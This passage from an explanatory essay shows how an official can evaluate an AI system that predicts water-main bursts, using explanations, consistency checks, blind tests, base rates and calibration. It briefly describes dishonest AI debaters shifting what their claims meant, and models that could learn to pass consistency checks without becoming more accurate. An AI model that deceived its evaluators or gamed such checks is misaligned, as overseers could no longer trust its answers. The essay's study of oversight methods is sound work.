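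It isn't clear that larger models will fix this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain an answer by editing the input so that their answer would change, and larger models succeeded much more often. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the leading companies' models. Asking a model to explain itself can also change what it decides, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so the official might be reading reasons for a slightly different prediction from the one on her list.

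Even a perfectly faithful explanation would only describe what the system used. A system that ranked blocks only by pipe age could report this truthfully, but in Syracuse its list would have been hardly better than chance.

### What explanations do to their readers

Explanations might still be useful if they helped people judge when to follow the advice. However, Zhang and colleagues cite two experiments in which explanations did not prevent over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong.

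In the first, from 2021, Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people make decisions with AI advice. Some participants saw the advice with a simple explanation. Others used designs meant to make them think for themselves, such as one that had them decide before seeing the advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. That is a problem for any city that wants its staff to use such a design willingly.

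In the second, Si and colleagues (2024) had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims using either search results or a language model's explanations. People worked faster with the explanations and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe the explanations even when these were wrong. When the model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, people over-relied on it less but did no better than with search results.

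Zhang and colleagues also mention a 2025 finding that explanations optimised to sound plausible can mislead users. But they also mention an exploratory study from the same year in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they could deliberate with it about graduate admissions.

Fok and Weld (2024) argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it makes the AI system's answer easier to verify. In their view, explanations often fail to help because most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

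If they are right, faithfulness matters less than it first appears. The model's account of adding 36 and 59 was unfaithful, but it still proved that the answer is 95, and anyone who can carry a 1 can check it. In the Mill Street case, the chatbot's reasons may be faithful, but checking them still doesn't tell the official whether the main will burst. If the chatbot instead replied that a sensor on Mill Street had picked up the sound of running water every night since November, she could send somebody to listen and have a small hole dug before deciding whether to replace the main.

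An explanation can also be useful when it discredits a prediction. If the system put Mill Street on the list because a clerk had entered the pipe's date as 1391, its explanation could expose the error. So it makes sense for the official to ask why, as long as she treats a sensible reply as only weak evidence that the main will burst.

### Questioning a saved copy

The other way to question a system is to see whether it contradicts itself. Barnes and Christiano built a version of this into their debates because dishonest debaters would make vague statements early on and later give them whatever meaning was most convenient.

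Suppose a debater claims that the Mill Street main is "in poor condition". When the opponent points out that it hasn't leaked for nine years, the debater says it was talking about corrosion. When the opponent produces a measurement of the pipe wall, the debater says it meant the joints. Each answer sounds reasonable, and a judge who knows nothing about pipes may not notice that the meaning of the claim keeps changing.

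The remedy is called cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system running the debate saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask this copy clarifying questions and quote its answers to the judge. The copy doesn't know where the debate has gone since it was saved. If it says that "poor condition" meant corrosion, the debater can't later say the phrase referred to the joints without contradicting it. A dishonest debater therefore has to either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent a fixed claim to attack, or risk an inconsistency that the judge can see.

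This works on a false story with many details, but a pattern-based claim may have hardly any. If a debater says only that mains like this one tend to burst, its copy can say the same, whether or not it is true. The opponent could ask which mains the debater means and look them up, but that checks the claim against the record, not against the copy's answers. Questioning copies separately is more useful to the official, and she doesn't need an opponent to do it. She can ask the system related questions in separate conversations, so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another, and compare the answers herself.

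### Answers that cannot all be right

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this into a general method. A person may be unable to judge any single answer but still know how the true answers must be related. For instance, a football team's chance of winning a tournament can't be higher than its chance of getting through the group stage. If a system's answers break such a rule, at least one of them must be wrong, although the rule doesn't show which.

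Chess is a good test because programs play it far better than people do. Fluri and colleagues examined Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A beginner can't tell whether a rating is right, but can understand that if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In another position, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning, but no chance after Black played the move Leela recommended.

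These errors were rare, but a targeted search for contradictions found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did. Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations before rating a position reduced the failures, but only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

The same method works where people dispute the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, and then changed their criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to an otherwise identical suspect with a worse record. In a separate test, they had another model predict whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. When it predicted none, rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed the prediction half the time.

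It is safer for the official to check the system's answers against rules that hold whatever is true of pipes. For example, the chance of a burst within two years can't be lower than the chance within one, and the chance of a burst somewhere on the block can't be lower than the chance on its northern half. A rule that older pipes should always get a higher risk than newer ones could lead her to mistake a real pattern for an error, because in Syracuse the year of installation mattered as well as age.

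Suppose she asks the system four questions in separate conversations and gets these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is a severe winter? | 30% |
| If the winter is severe, how likely is the main to burst? | 40% |
| If the winter is not severe, how likely is it to burst? | 10% |
| How likely is the main to burst this year? | 35% |

Each answer looks plausible by itself. But the law of total probability says that the overall chance must be the average of the chances in the two kinds of winter, weighted by how likely each kind is:

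0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

The first three answers imply a 19 per cent chance of a burst, but the fourth answer is 35 per cent. To get 35 per cent from the second and third answers, the chance of a severe winter would have to be about 83 per cent. The official can check this against weather records. If severe winters come about three years in ten, the mistake is probably in one of the answers about the pipe, though she can't tell which one. She shouldn't rely on the 35 per cent until somebody has found the mistake. Knowing this is useful if she would replace the main at 35 per cent but not at 19.

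Small discrepancies hardly matter, so it helps to measure how serious a contradiction is. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) does this by calculating the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one for each party, that pay a dollar if that party wins. Someone who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, for a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents.

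Their actual measure is the profit that a clever bettor could guarantee against an automated market that uses the forecaster's probabilities as its prices. For a claim with stated probability *a*, whose negation has stated probability *b*, it equals

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This is zero when the two probabilities add up to 100 per cent. It is about 0.01 for probabilities of 50 and 60 per cent, and about 0.04 for 60 and 60. Paleka and colleagues take the first of these values as the threshold for a failure. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed on 58 per cent of the pairs they made from questions on forecasting websites.

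Newer models do better, at least on easy checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to different outcomes of one event, such as bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 and above $220,000, and most models scored very well. The check in the table is harder. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) ran it on seven recent models, using questions that depended on something the model had to infer, such as whether a news source was careful, given its past reports. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the answers implied by their other probabilities by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Smaller or cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were considerably less consistent.

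Some of these contradictions arose because the answers changed with the wording of the question, and averaging over several wordings would reduce them. Others persisted however Potash worded the question. An official who finds a contradiction should therefore ask again in different words before giving it much weight.

### How much consistency is worth

Contradictions between a system's answers are a useful warning of error. Potash could calculate the true probability for every question, and within each of the seven models, the answers that disagreed most with the model's other answers tended to be furthest from the truth. The errors in strongly inconsistent answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times as big as those in nearly consistent ones. This is partly arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Still, if the official can afford to have an engineer inspect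 only ten of the listed blocks, she might include those where the system's answers disagree.

She shouldn't assume that the answer built up from parts is closer to the truth. It usually was for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer was usually closer.

Consistency is a less reliable way to compare whole systems. Paleka and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, forecasters who broke a rule about conditional probabilities more badly were also less accurate, with a correlation of 0.92. But on their other set, the correlation for the simple negation check was −0.36, so the less consistent forecasters were, if anything, more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also note that part of the overall relationship may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

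A system can pass many consistency checks even if its answers are uninformative. For example, a forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question will stay consistent when someone negates or rephrases the question. Even when the models in Potash's experiment were almost perfectly consistent, their answers were off by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points on average for probabilities near 50 per cent.

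Forcing a system to be consistent also doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious failures on the negation check fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but serious failures on rephrased questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's probabilities to remove a particular kind of contradiction, and accuracy did not reliably improve. They warn that a model trained to pass such checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better, which would make the checks much less useful to an overseer.

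The best recent result came from using a model's written reasoning as well as its probabilities. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with forecasts by GPT-5.1, which often contradicted itself on related questions even with access to news searches. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts removed all the contradictions but increased the forecasting error by 4 per cent. They then trained a small model to reconcile the forecasts using the written reasoning behind each one, and scored it partly on what actually happened. This removed 82 to 90 per cent of the inconsistency, depending on the rule, and cut the error by 9.3 per cent, compared with only 2.7 per cent without the written reasoning. So a model's stated reasons can help identify which of its answers to trust, even though they may not accurately describe how it reached them.

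That training included real outcomes, which may matter more than consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when developers trained forecasters on how events turned out, the forecasters also contradicted themselves less.

The official's four questions show why checking answers for consistency can't replace checking them against outcomes. Suppose the true chances of a burst are 40 per cent in a severe winter, 10 per cent in any other winter and 19 per cent overall, but the system doubles all three. It answers 80, 20 and 38 per cent, and correctly puts the chance of a severe winter at 30 per cent. These answers pass the check, since 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. If she asked about other mains in the same way, the answers would be just as consistent. To find the mistake, she would have to count how many of the mains that the system gave a 38 per cent chance actually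 burst.

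## Measuring error rates on cases with known answers

The city's archive covers thousands of mains whose later history anyone can look up, so the official can count how often the system would have been right about them. She can do this without understanding how the system works.

Forensic scientists have argued over this kind of test for years, because their field relies on experts in much the same position as the pipe system. A fingerprint examiner compares a smudged print from a crime scene with a clean one from a suspect and judges whether the same finger left both. She can point to ridges that look alike, but no fixed rule determines how much likeness is enough. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed the evidence for several such methods. It concluded that when a method depends on an examiner's judgement, researchers can establish its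 reliability only by giving many examiners many problems with known answers and counting the mistakes. This is called a black-box study. *Explosive detection canines in the field* takes the same approach to sniffer dogs, which can't give reasons.

An expert's everyday experience is a poor substitute for such a test. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that the bureau's error rate was one in 11 million, because it had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. As PCAST points out, this assumes that every mistake had been discovered. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports that 85 per cent of the 169 examiners tested wrongly excluded at least one matching print. Yet 65 per cent of the participants had said they weren't aware of making that mistake since their training.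 Similarly, a city that replaces every listed main is unlikely to learn which ones didn't need replacing.

### Building a blind test

A blind test uses cases with known answers and hides those answers from the system and from whoever runs it. The official could choose a past year, say 2023, give the system everything the city knew on 1 January of that year, and ask for its list. She would then compare the list with the year's repairs.

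She should choose the mains herself, either at random or by taking all of them, because the choice of cases can greatly change the measured error rate. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether a particular gun fired them. In four of the studies that PCAST reviewed, the right gun was always among the candidates, so an examiner could get a perfect score by picking the closest match. The examiners made two false identifications in more than 10,000 answers. The Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a more realistic test in which two thirds of the comparisons involved the wrong gun. On those comparisons, examiners made a false identification in 1 of every 66 definite answers.

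The measured error rate also depends on how difficult the cases are. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, examine the tests that a commercial company sells to crime laboratories. Error rates on its firearms tests are generally 1 per cent or less, and the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. In 2023, however, one test asked about four bullets, none of which came from the gun in question. On three of them, examiners wrongly reported a match 19.2 per cent of the time. The fourth came from a different type of gun, and almost everyone got it right. Including that bullet would lower the error rate to 14.5 per cent. A vendor of pipe software could improve its score in the same way by testing on a lot of new plastic pipe, which rarely breaks.

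Someone other than the vendor has to hold the answers. People tend to find the answer they know others expect. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI examiner matched a print from the scene to an innocent man in Oregon, and a second examiner, who knew of the match, confirmed it. With software, the answers are more likely to leak through the data. The test is worthless if the vendor trained the system on the 2023 repairs. A less obvious leak could come from a field such as "date last inspected", if repair crews updated it whenever they dug up a burst main. The system could then find the burst mains just by picking out recent dates. The official therefore needs a copy of the records as they stood on 1 January, not the current file with the repairs taken out.

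The official also has to decide in advance what counts as an error. A fingerprint study by the Miami-Dade police found 42 false identifications among 995 definite answers, a rate of 4.2 per cent. The researchers thought that 35 of the 42 were probably clerical slips, and excluding those would lower the rate to 0.7 per cent. PCAST objected to removing errors after seeing the results. A clerical slip can also send the wrong person to prison, so it is hard to see why a court would want the lower figure. For the water mains, the official might count only breaks that flooded a street or building, and she should write down that rule before anyone sees the list.

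The test must cover the system that the city will use. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, accept that fingerprint examiners did well in black-box studies, but argue that the results aren't tied to any defined method. Each examiner works in her own way, so it is unclear how well the measured error rate predicts anyone else's. Software has an advantage here because the city can test the exact version it will run, but it loses that advantage when the vendor sends an update. The city may also need to test the official along with the system because, as with a sniffer dog and its handler, either can cause an error. If the official removes blocks from the list whenever they look safe to her, the system's record no longer describes the city's decisions.

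PCAST also wanted more than one group, each with no stake in the outcome, to run such studies. The study by Ulery and colleagues was well designed, but FBI scientists helped conduct it. PCAST found only one properly designed study of firearms analysis and concluded that the method did not yet meet its standard.

### What a clean score shows

A system that makes no errors on 100 test cases could still have an error rate well above zero, because one that errs occasionally will sometimes get through 100 cases without a mistake.

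If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With no errors in 100 cases, the bound is about 3 per cent. With no errors in 10 cases, the approximation is too rough, and the exact bound is 26 per cent. The official would need about 3,000 cases without an error to bring the bound down to one in a thousand.

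The 3 rises to about 4.7 if there is one error, 6.3 if there are two and 11.8 if there are six. Ulery and colleagues found six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers. PCAST excluded the 455 comparisons that examiners had called inconclusive, leaving 3,628. The observed rate is then 0.17 per cent and the upper bound is 11.8/3,628, or about 0.33 per cent. PCAST recommended giving juries the upper bound because the true rate could reasonably be that high.

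The 95 per cent describes how the test performs in general, not the chance that a particular system with a clean score is under the bound. A system with a true error rate of 3 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 cases without an error. If twenty vendors each submit such a system, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one gets a perfect score, and that vendor will probably advertise it. The official should therefore ask how many systems the city tried before it found this one, and retest the winner on fresh cases.

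The assumption most likely to fail is that the cases are independent. A hundred mains laid by one contractor in the same clay are closer to one case than to a hundred, since whatever misleads the system about one will probably mislead it about the rest. Errors also clustered in the forensic studies. In the Ames test, 5 of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. In the study by Ulery and colleagues, four of the five crime-scene prints that led to false identifications came from galvanised metal, compared with 18 per cent of all crime-scene prints in the non-matching pairs.

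A system with a low average error rate can therefore still do badly on one group of cases. The official cares most about old cast-iron mains in corrosive soil, because those are what lie under Mill Street, and she can calculate a separate error rate for them. But if only 30 of her 300 test cases are of that kind and the system makes no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate for such mains is still nearly 10 per cent.

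### When the answer is "inconclusive"

Some cases may not get a definite answer. The pipe software might mark some blocks "insufficient data", and fingerprint and firearms examiners may call a comparison inconclusive. Researchers have disagreed for years over how to score such answers, and the choice can make the same experts' error rates look very low or very high.

Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, report an FBI study with 173 volunteers. They deliberately chose guns and ammunition that make comparison hard. These are the results for bullets:

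| Examiner's decision | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,076 (76.6%) | 20 (0.7%) |
| Inconclusive | 288 (20.5%) | 1,861 (65.5%) |
| Elimination | 41 (2.9%) | 961 (33.8%) |

Monson and colleagues divide the 20 false identifications by all 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns and get 0.7 per cent. Leaving out the inconclusive answers, as PCAST does, gives 20 out of 981, or 2.0 per cent. If every inconclusive answer counted as an error, the rate would be 66 per cent.

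PCAST defends its approach with an extreme example. Suppose a method gives 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false identifications in 1,000 tests. Its error rate over all tests is 1 per cent, but every result a prosecutor could use is wrong. Monson and colleagues argue against counting inconclusive answers as errors, because a fired bullet doesn't always carry enough marks for a firm conclusion, and an examiner who is unsure should say so instead of guessing. *Blind testing in firearms* compares an inconclusive answer to the detection limit of a chemical test, below which the instrument can't measure anything, but adds that such an answer can also indicate a mistake in the analysis.

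Some critics want a middle course. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 proposal by Dror and Scurich to count an inconclusive answer as an error if the evidence was good enough to support a definite one. A panel of experts, or the majority of examiners in a study, would decide whether it was. But the majority can be wrong. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study with 45 cases in which one examiner reported a match although the consensus was that the prints came from different people. The consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

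Swofford and colleagues think no single error rate is enough to describe how well a method performs. They imagine one method that calls every comparison inconclusive and another that gets every comparison right. Neither makes a false identification or a false exclusion, so both have error rates of zero, but only the second is useful. They recommend reporting how often each answer occurs for matching and for non-matching pairs, as in the table above. This seems right, and it makes the report only slightly longer.

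The full table also shows that an inconclusive answer is evidence. In the FBI study, inconclusive answers were about three times as common for bullets from different guns as for bullets from the same gun. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 examiners, also found that they were more common for different guns, and so pointed towards innocence. A juror who hears that the examiner "could not exclude" the suspect's gun would probably take it as evidence of guilt.

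The official can ask for the same table. If the software marks a tenth of the city's mains "insufficient data", she should look up how many of them burst. They may be the oldest mains, with the worst records, and a vendor could make its error rate look very good by making no predictions for them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a well-tested system can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the city has 10,000 mains, of which 100 will burst this year. The system flags 90 per cent of the mains that will burst and 5 per cent of those that won't. It therefore flags 90 mains that will burst and 495 that won't, so about 85 per cent of its alarms are false.

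The AI correctly flags 90 of the 100 mains that will burst, but it also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 that won't, which is 495. The official therefore receives a list of 585 mains, of which 90 will burst, so a flagged main has about a 15 per cent chance of bursting. The chance is this low because the base rate, the share of all mains that burst, is only 1 per cent.

The vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 95 per cent accurate, since it is right about 9,495 of the 10,000 mains. But a system that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate. The official needs to know what share of bursting mains the system catches and what share of sound mains it flags, and she has to combine both figures with the base rate in her city. If the vendor cut false alarms from 5 to 1 per cent, the list would shrink to 189 mains, and nearly half of them would burst. If she used the original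 system only in a district where one main in ten bursts, two thirds of its flags would be right.

The same arithmetic applies to fingerprints. In the study by Ulery and colleagues, about 59 per cent of the relevant comparisons were of matching prints, and 99.8 per cent of the identifications were correct. They stress that this figure depends on the proportion of matching pairs. Examiners in the study identified about 62 per cent of matching pairs and wrongly identified about 0.15 per cent of non-matching pairs. If only one pair in a thousand matched, examiners performing at the same rates would make about 62 correct identifications and 147 false ones in 100,000 comparisons, so roughly 70 per cent of their identifications would be wrong.

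Low base rates also make it hard to measure how many bursts a system misses. If the official tests it on 300 mains chosen at random, only about three of them will have burst. The system could miss all three and still be right 99 per cent of the time. She should include many more burst mains in the test, as researchers do with matching prints, and measure the two error rates separately. The share of flags that are correct in the test won't apply to the city, where burst mains are much rarer.

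Whether 15 per cent is good enough depends on what she does with the list. It is fifteen times the city's average, which easily justifies sending someone with a listening device but may not justify closing a shopping street for weeks.

### Scoring probabilities

Many systems give a probability instead of a yes or no, so a single outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was right. If the system gives the Mill Street main a 38 per cent chance of bursting and the main holds, that is only weak evidence against the system. The official can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. She collects the mains to which the system gave about a 38 per cent chance and checks whether about 38 per cent of them burst.

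If there were 200 of them, about 76 should have burst. If only 38 did, the true rate is nearer 19 per cent, and the system's probabilities are probably about twice as high as they should be. She needs a fair number of cases to check this. With only ten such mains, she would expect about four to burst, but even if the system were perfectly calibrated, two or fewer would burst about one time in five.

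A well-calibrated system isn't necessarily useful. If 1 per cent of the city's mains burst each year, a system that gives every main a 1 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the official choose where to dig. She needs a score that also rewards a system for giving higher probabilities to the mains that burst. The most common one is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since the 1950s. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a burst as 1 and no burst as 0, so lower is better. A 38 per cent forecast scores (0.38 − 1)² = 0.38 if the main bursts and 0.38² = 0.14 if it doesn't.

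The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right depends only on the true chance, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. For mains with a true chance of 19 per cent, a forecast of 19 per cent has an expected score of 0.154. Doubling the forecast to 38 per cent and lowering it to zero both give a worse score of 0.190, because each forecast is off by 19 points.

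Someone who would rather replace ten sound pipes than suffer one flood may disagree with that, and the score does not reflect such preferences. It is also very small when events are rare. The system that gives all 10,000 mains a 1 per cent chance scores 0.0099, which looks very good. A better system that gives the 585 flagged mains a 15.4 per cent chance each and the remaining 9,415 a 0.1 per cent chance each scores 0.0086. The official should ask for the improvement over the constant forecast, which is 13 per cent, rather than the score alone.

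### Tested or understood

Even if the system passes all of these tests, nobody may be able to explain its list. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has always been in this position and has often been right to accept it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone discovered how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. In London's view, when our knowledge of causes is incomplete, the ability to explain a result matters less than the ability to produce and verify it. If a hospital chose a less accurate system because its reasoning was easier to follow, some patients would get avoidable wrong diagnoses.

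Explanations can also mislead doctors. In the 1980s, many doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular beats were known to precede sudden death. The reasoning was good, and each step seemed supported. But when researchers ran a trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took the other side in the same year, in a paper titled *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that people don't usually have to choose between accuracy and understanding. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and which may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin describes a one-sentence rule that predicts an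 arrest within two years for anyone with more than three prior offences, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. It is also much easier to correct. If a clerk mistypes a defendant's record, the defendant can see that the rule has used the wrong number, but an error among 130 inputs to a secret formula may go unnoticed.

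In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues gave another reason for caution, describing models that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die so that hospitals could send the others home. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. This was true in the data because hospitals had treated such patients as emergencies and often put them in intensive care. Sending them home based on the model's predictions could have killed some of them. Researchers noticed the problem because the model consisted of readable rules. They decided not to risk using a more accurate neural network trained on the same data.

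A blind test would not have caught this. The patients in the test would have received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so the prediction would have been correct. The same could happen with water mains. If crews have always inspected the pipes around the hospital every spring, those pipes will rarely burst, and the system will learn that they are safe. A test on old records will confirm it. The pipes may start to burst only after the city relies on the list and stops inspecting them.

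London can answer that this is a reason to test the decision as well as the prediction, since doctors didn't accept aspirin merely because they could predict who would feel better. That answer works where someone can run a trial of the decision. Otherwise, Rudin's argument is stronger, because a readable model gives people a chance to notice the mistake.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how often a simple model does as well as a complex one, and the official can test this for her own case. Rudin's claim applies most clearly to tables of meaningful facts, such as the city's records. The official could ask an engineer or a university to fit a short scoring rule to the same records and give it the same blind test. If it does as well as the vendor's system, she should prefer it. Ranking by age alone did far worse than the full model in Syracuse, but that is about the crudest rule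 possible, and one that combines age, material, soil and past leaks might come much closer.

### Trying the decision itself

A large Swedish trial tested AI in breast screening in the way London's argument requires. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. A single radiologist then read most of the scans with low scores, two read those with high scores, and the system marked suspicious areas for them.

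Radiologists working with the AI system found 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, while two radiologists without it found 73.8 per cent, and the AI-supported readings didn't produce more false alarms. Interim results had already shown a 44 per cent reduction in reading work. Nobody had to explain how the system arrived at its scores. The asthma problem doesn't arise because the groups differed only by chance and in how the clinic read the scans. The trial also tested the radiologists and the system together, which is how a clinic would use them.

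These percentages depend on knowing which cancers the radiologists missed, and no one has a complete list of them. Researchers count a cancer as missed if doctors diagnose it between one screening and the next. A tumour that grows too slowly to cause trouble in that time is never counted as a miss, but it counts as a success if a radiologist finds it, so a method that found more harmless tumours would seem more sensitive. The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings is a better guide to whether the additional detections matter. It was 12 per cent lower with the AI system, but a difference of that size could have arisen by chance. There is good evidence that the system saves work without doing worse, but still only weak evidence that it prevents advanced cancers.

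### A hundred prescriptions, then five hundred

Most organisations can't run a trial with 100,000 people, and many will check an AI system's work as they go. *Becker's Hospital Review* described a good example in October 2026. Utah has approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Physicians approve each prescription before it takes effect for the first 100 patients, review each one afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

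If the first 100 reviews turn up no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3 per cent. If all 500 are free of errors, it falls to about 0.6 per cent, though a single error among the 500 would raise it to about 0.9 per cent. At 0.6 per cent, 60 of 10,000 patients could still get the wrong prescription. The state may reasonably accept that for creams that mostly cause dry skin when wrongly prescribed. It would be much harder to accept for isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, but the system isn't allowed to prescribe it.

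The calculation assumes that the physician notices every error. If she catches only four out of five, the bounds rise to about 3.8 and 0.75 per cent. She also sees the system's choice before making her own. Scurich and Albright criticise crime laboratories for the same practice, because a second examiner who knows the first one's answer tends to confirm it. The state could reduce this problem by having her write her own prescription for some patients before seeing the system's. Even then, she would be checking whether the choice was sensible, not whether the patient's skin got better.

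The bound also covers only the patients for whom the system wrote a prescription. The system probably should refer difficult cases to a doctor, but if it does, the 500 reviews provide no evidence about those cases. The bound also holds only if the system stays the same. If the company corrects the software after an error at patient 300, the count for the new version starts again at zero. The record may also not apply to later patients if they differ from the first 500.

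The weekly sample is meant to catch such changes, and how well it does so depends on its size. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and a software update raises the error rate to 5 per cent. The first week's sample has a 36 per cent chance of containing no errors. The chance that three weeks in a row contain none is about 5 per cent, so the state would probably find out within a month, but the system would keep treating patients in the meantime.

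## Whether a good record carries over to new cases

However well the system did in a blind test, the official can't conclude anything about Mill Street without a further assumption. Written out, her reasoning runs as follows:

1. In the test, about 15 per cent of the mains that the system flagged burst within the year.
2. The Mill Street main resembles those mains in every way that affects how often the system is right.
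3. The Mill Street main therefore has about a 15 per cent chance of bursting.

The test gives her the 15 per cent figure, but it is not evidence that the new cases resemble the tested ones. That claim is about both the pipes and the system, and she needs other evidence for it.

### Choosing the past cases

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone takes to resemble the present one. The choice is fairly easy for Mill Street, because the city has plenty of old cast iron in corrosive soil. But suppose the list also includes a block of Canal Street, where the city laid a new kind of plastic pipe four years ago. The test included no flagged mains made of this plastic. The official's results might look like this, with the last column giving the range of true rates that would fit the count:

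| Past cases | Flagged | Burst | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mains | 585 | 90 | 15% | 13–19% |
| Mains of PVC, an older plastic | 40 | 2 | 5% | 1–17% |
| Mains under ten years old | 12 | 3 | 25% | 5–57% |
| Mains of the new plastic | 0 | 0 | unknown | unknown |

She could defend a figure of 15, 5 or 25 per cent, depending on whether she groups the Canal Street main with all the city's mains, the plastic ones or the young ones. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866. Any single thing has countless properties, and each puts it in a different class with its own frequency. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". His rule excludes the class of mains made from the new plastic, because there are no statistics for it. But it doesn't help her choose between PVC mains and young mains,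 since neither group contains the other, and combining them into young PVC mains might leave her with only two cases.

Knowing why pipes fail might settle the matter, though more counting won't. An engineer could explain that iron mains often burst because corrosion has thinned the wall. Plastic doesn't corrode that way, and when a plastic main fails within a few years, it is more likely because the crew joined it badly or laid it on sharp stones. If so, the system's record on old iron is nearly useless for Canal Street, and its record on PVC is somewhat better. Another city's experience with the same plastic would be better still. The official can follow this argument about which cases to compare the main with, even though the engineer can't say whether it will burst.

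She can also test how well the system predicts bursts in a material it wasn't trained on. The vendor could train a copy on records that exclude PVC mains, then have it predict which PVC mains burst, and do the same with ductile iron. If the copies do no better than chance on the excluded material, she should ignore the flag on Canal Street. If they do well each time, she has some reason to think the system's skill carries over, although a handful of materials is a small sample.

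### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Canal Street is at least visibly unusual, but often nothing in the records marks the new cases as different, and the system keeps making confident predictions for them. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it is now used on.

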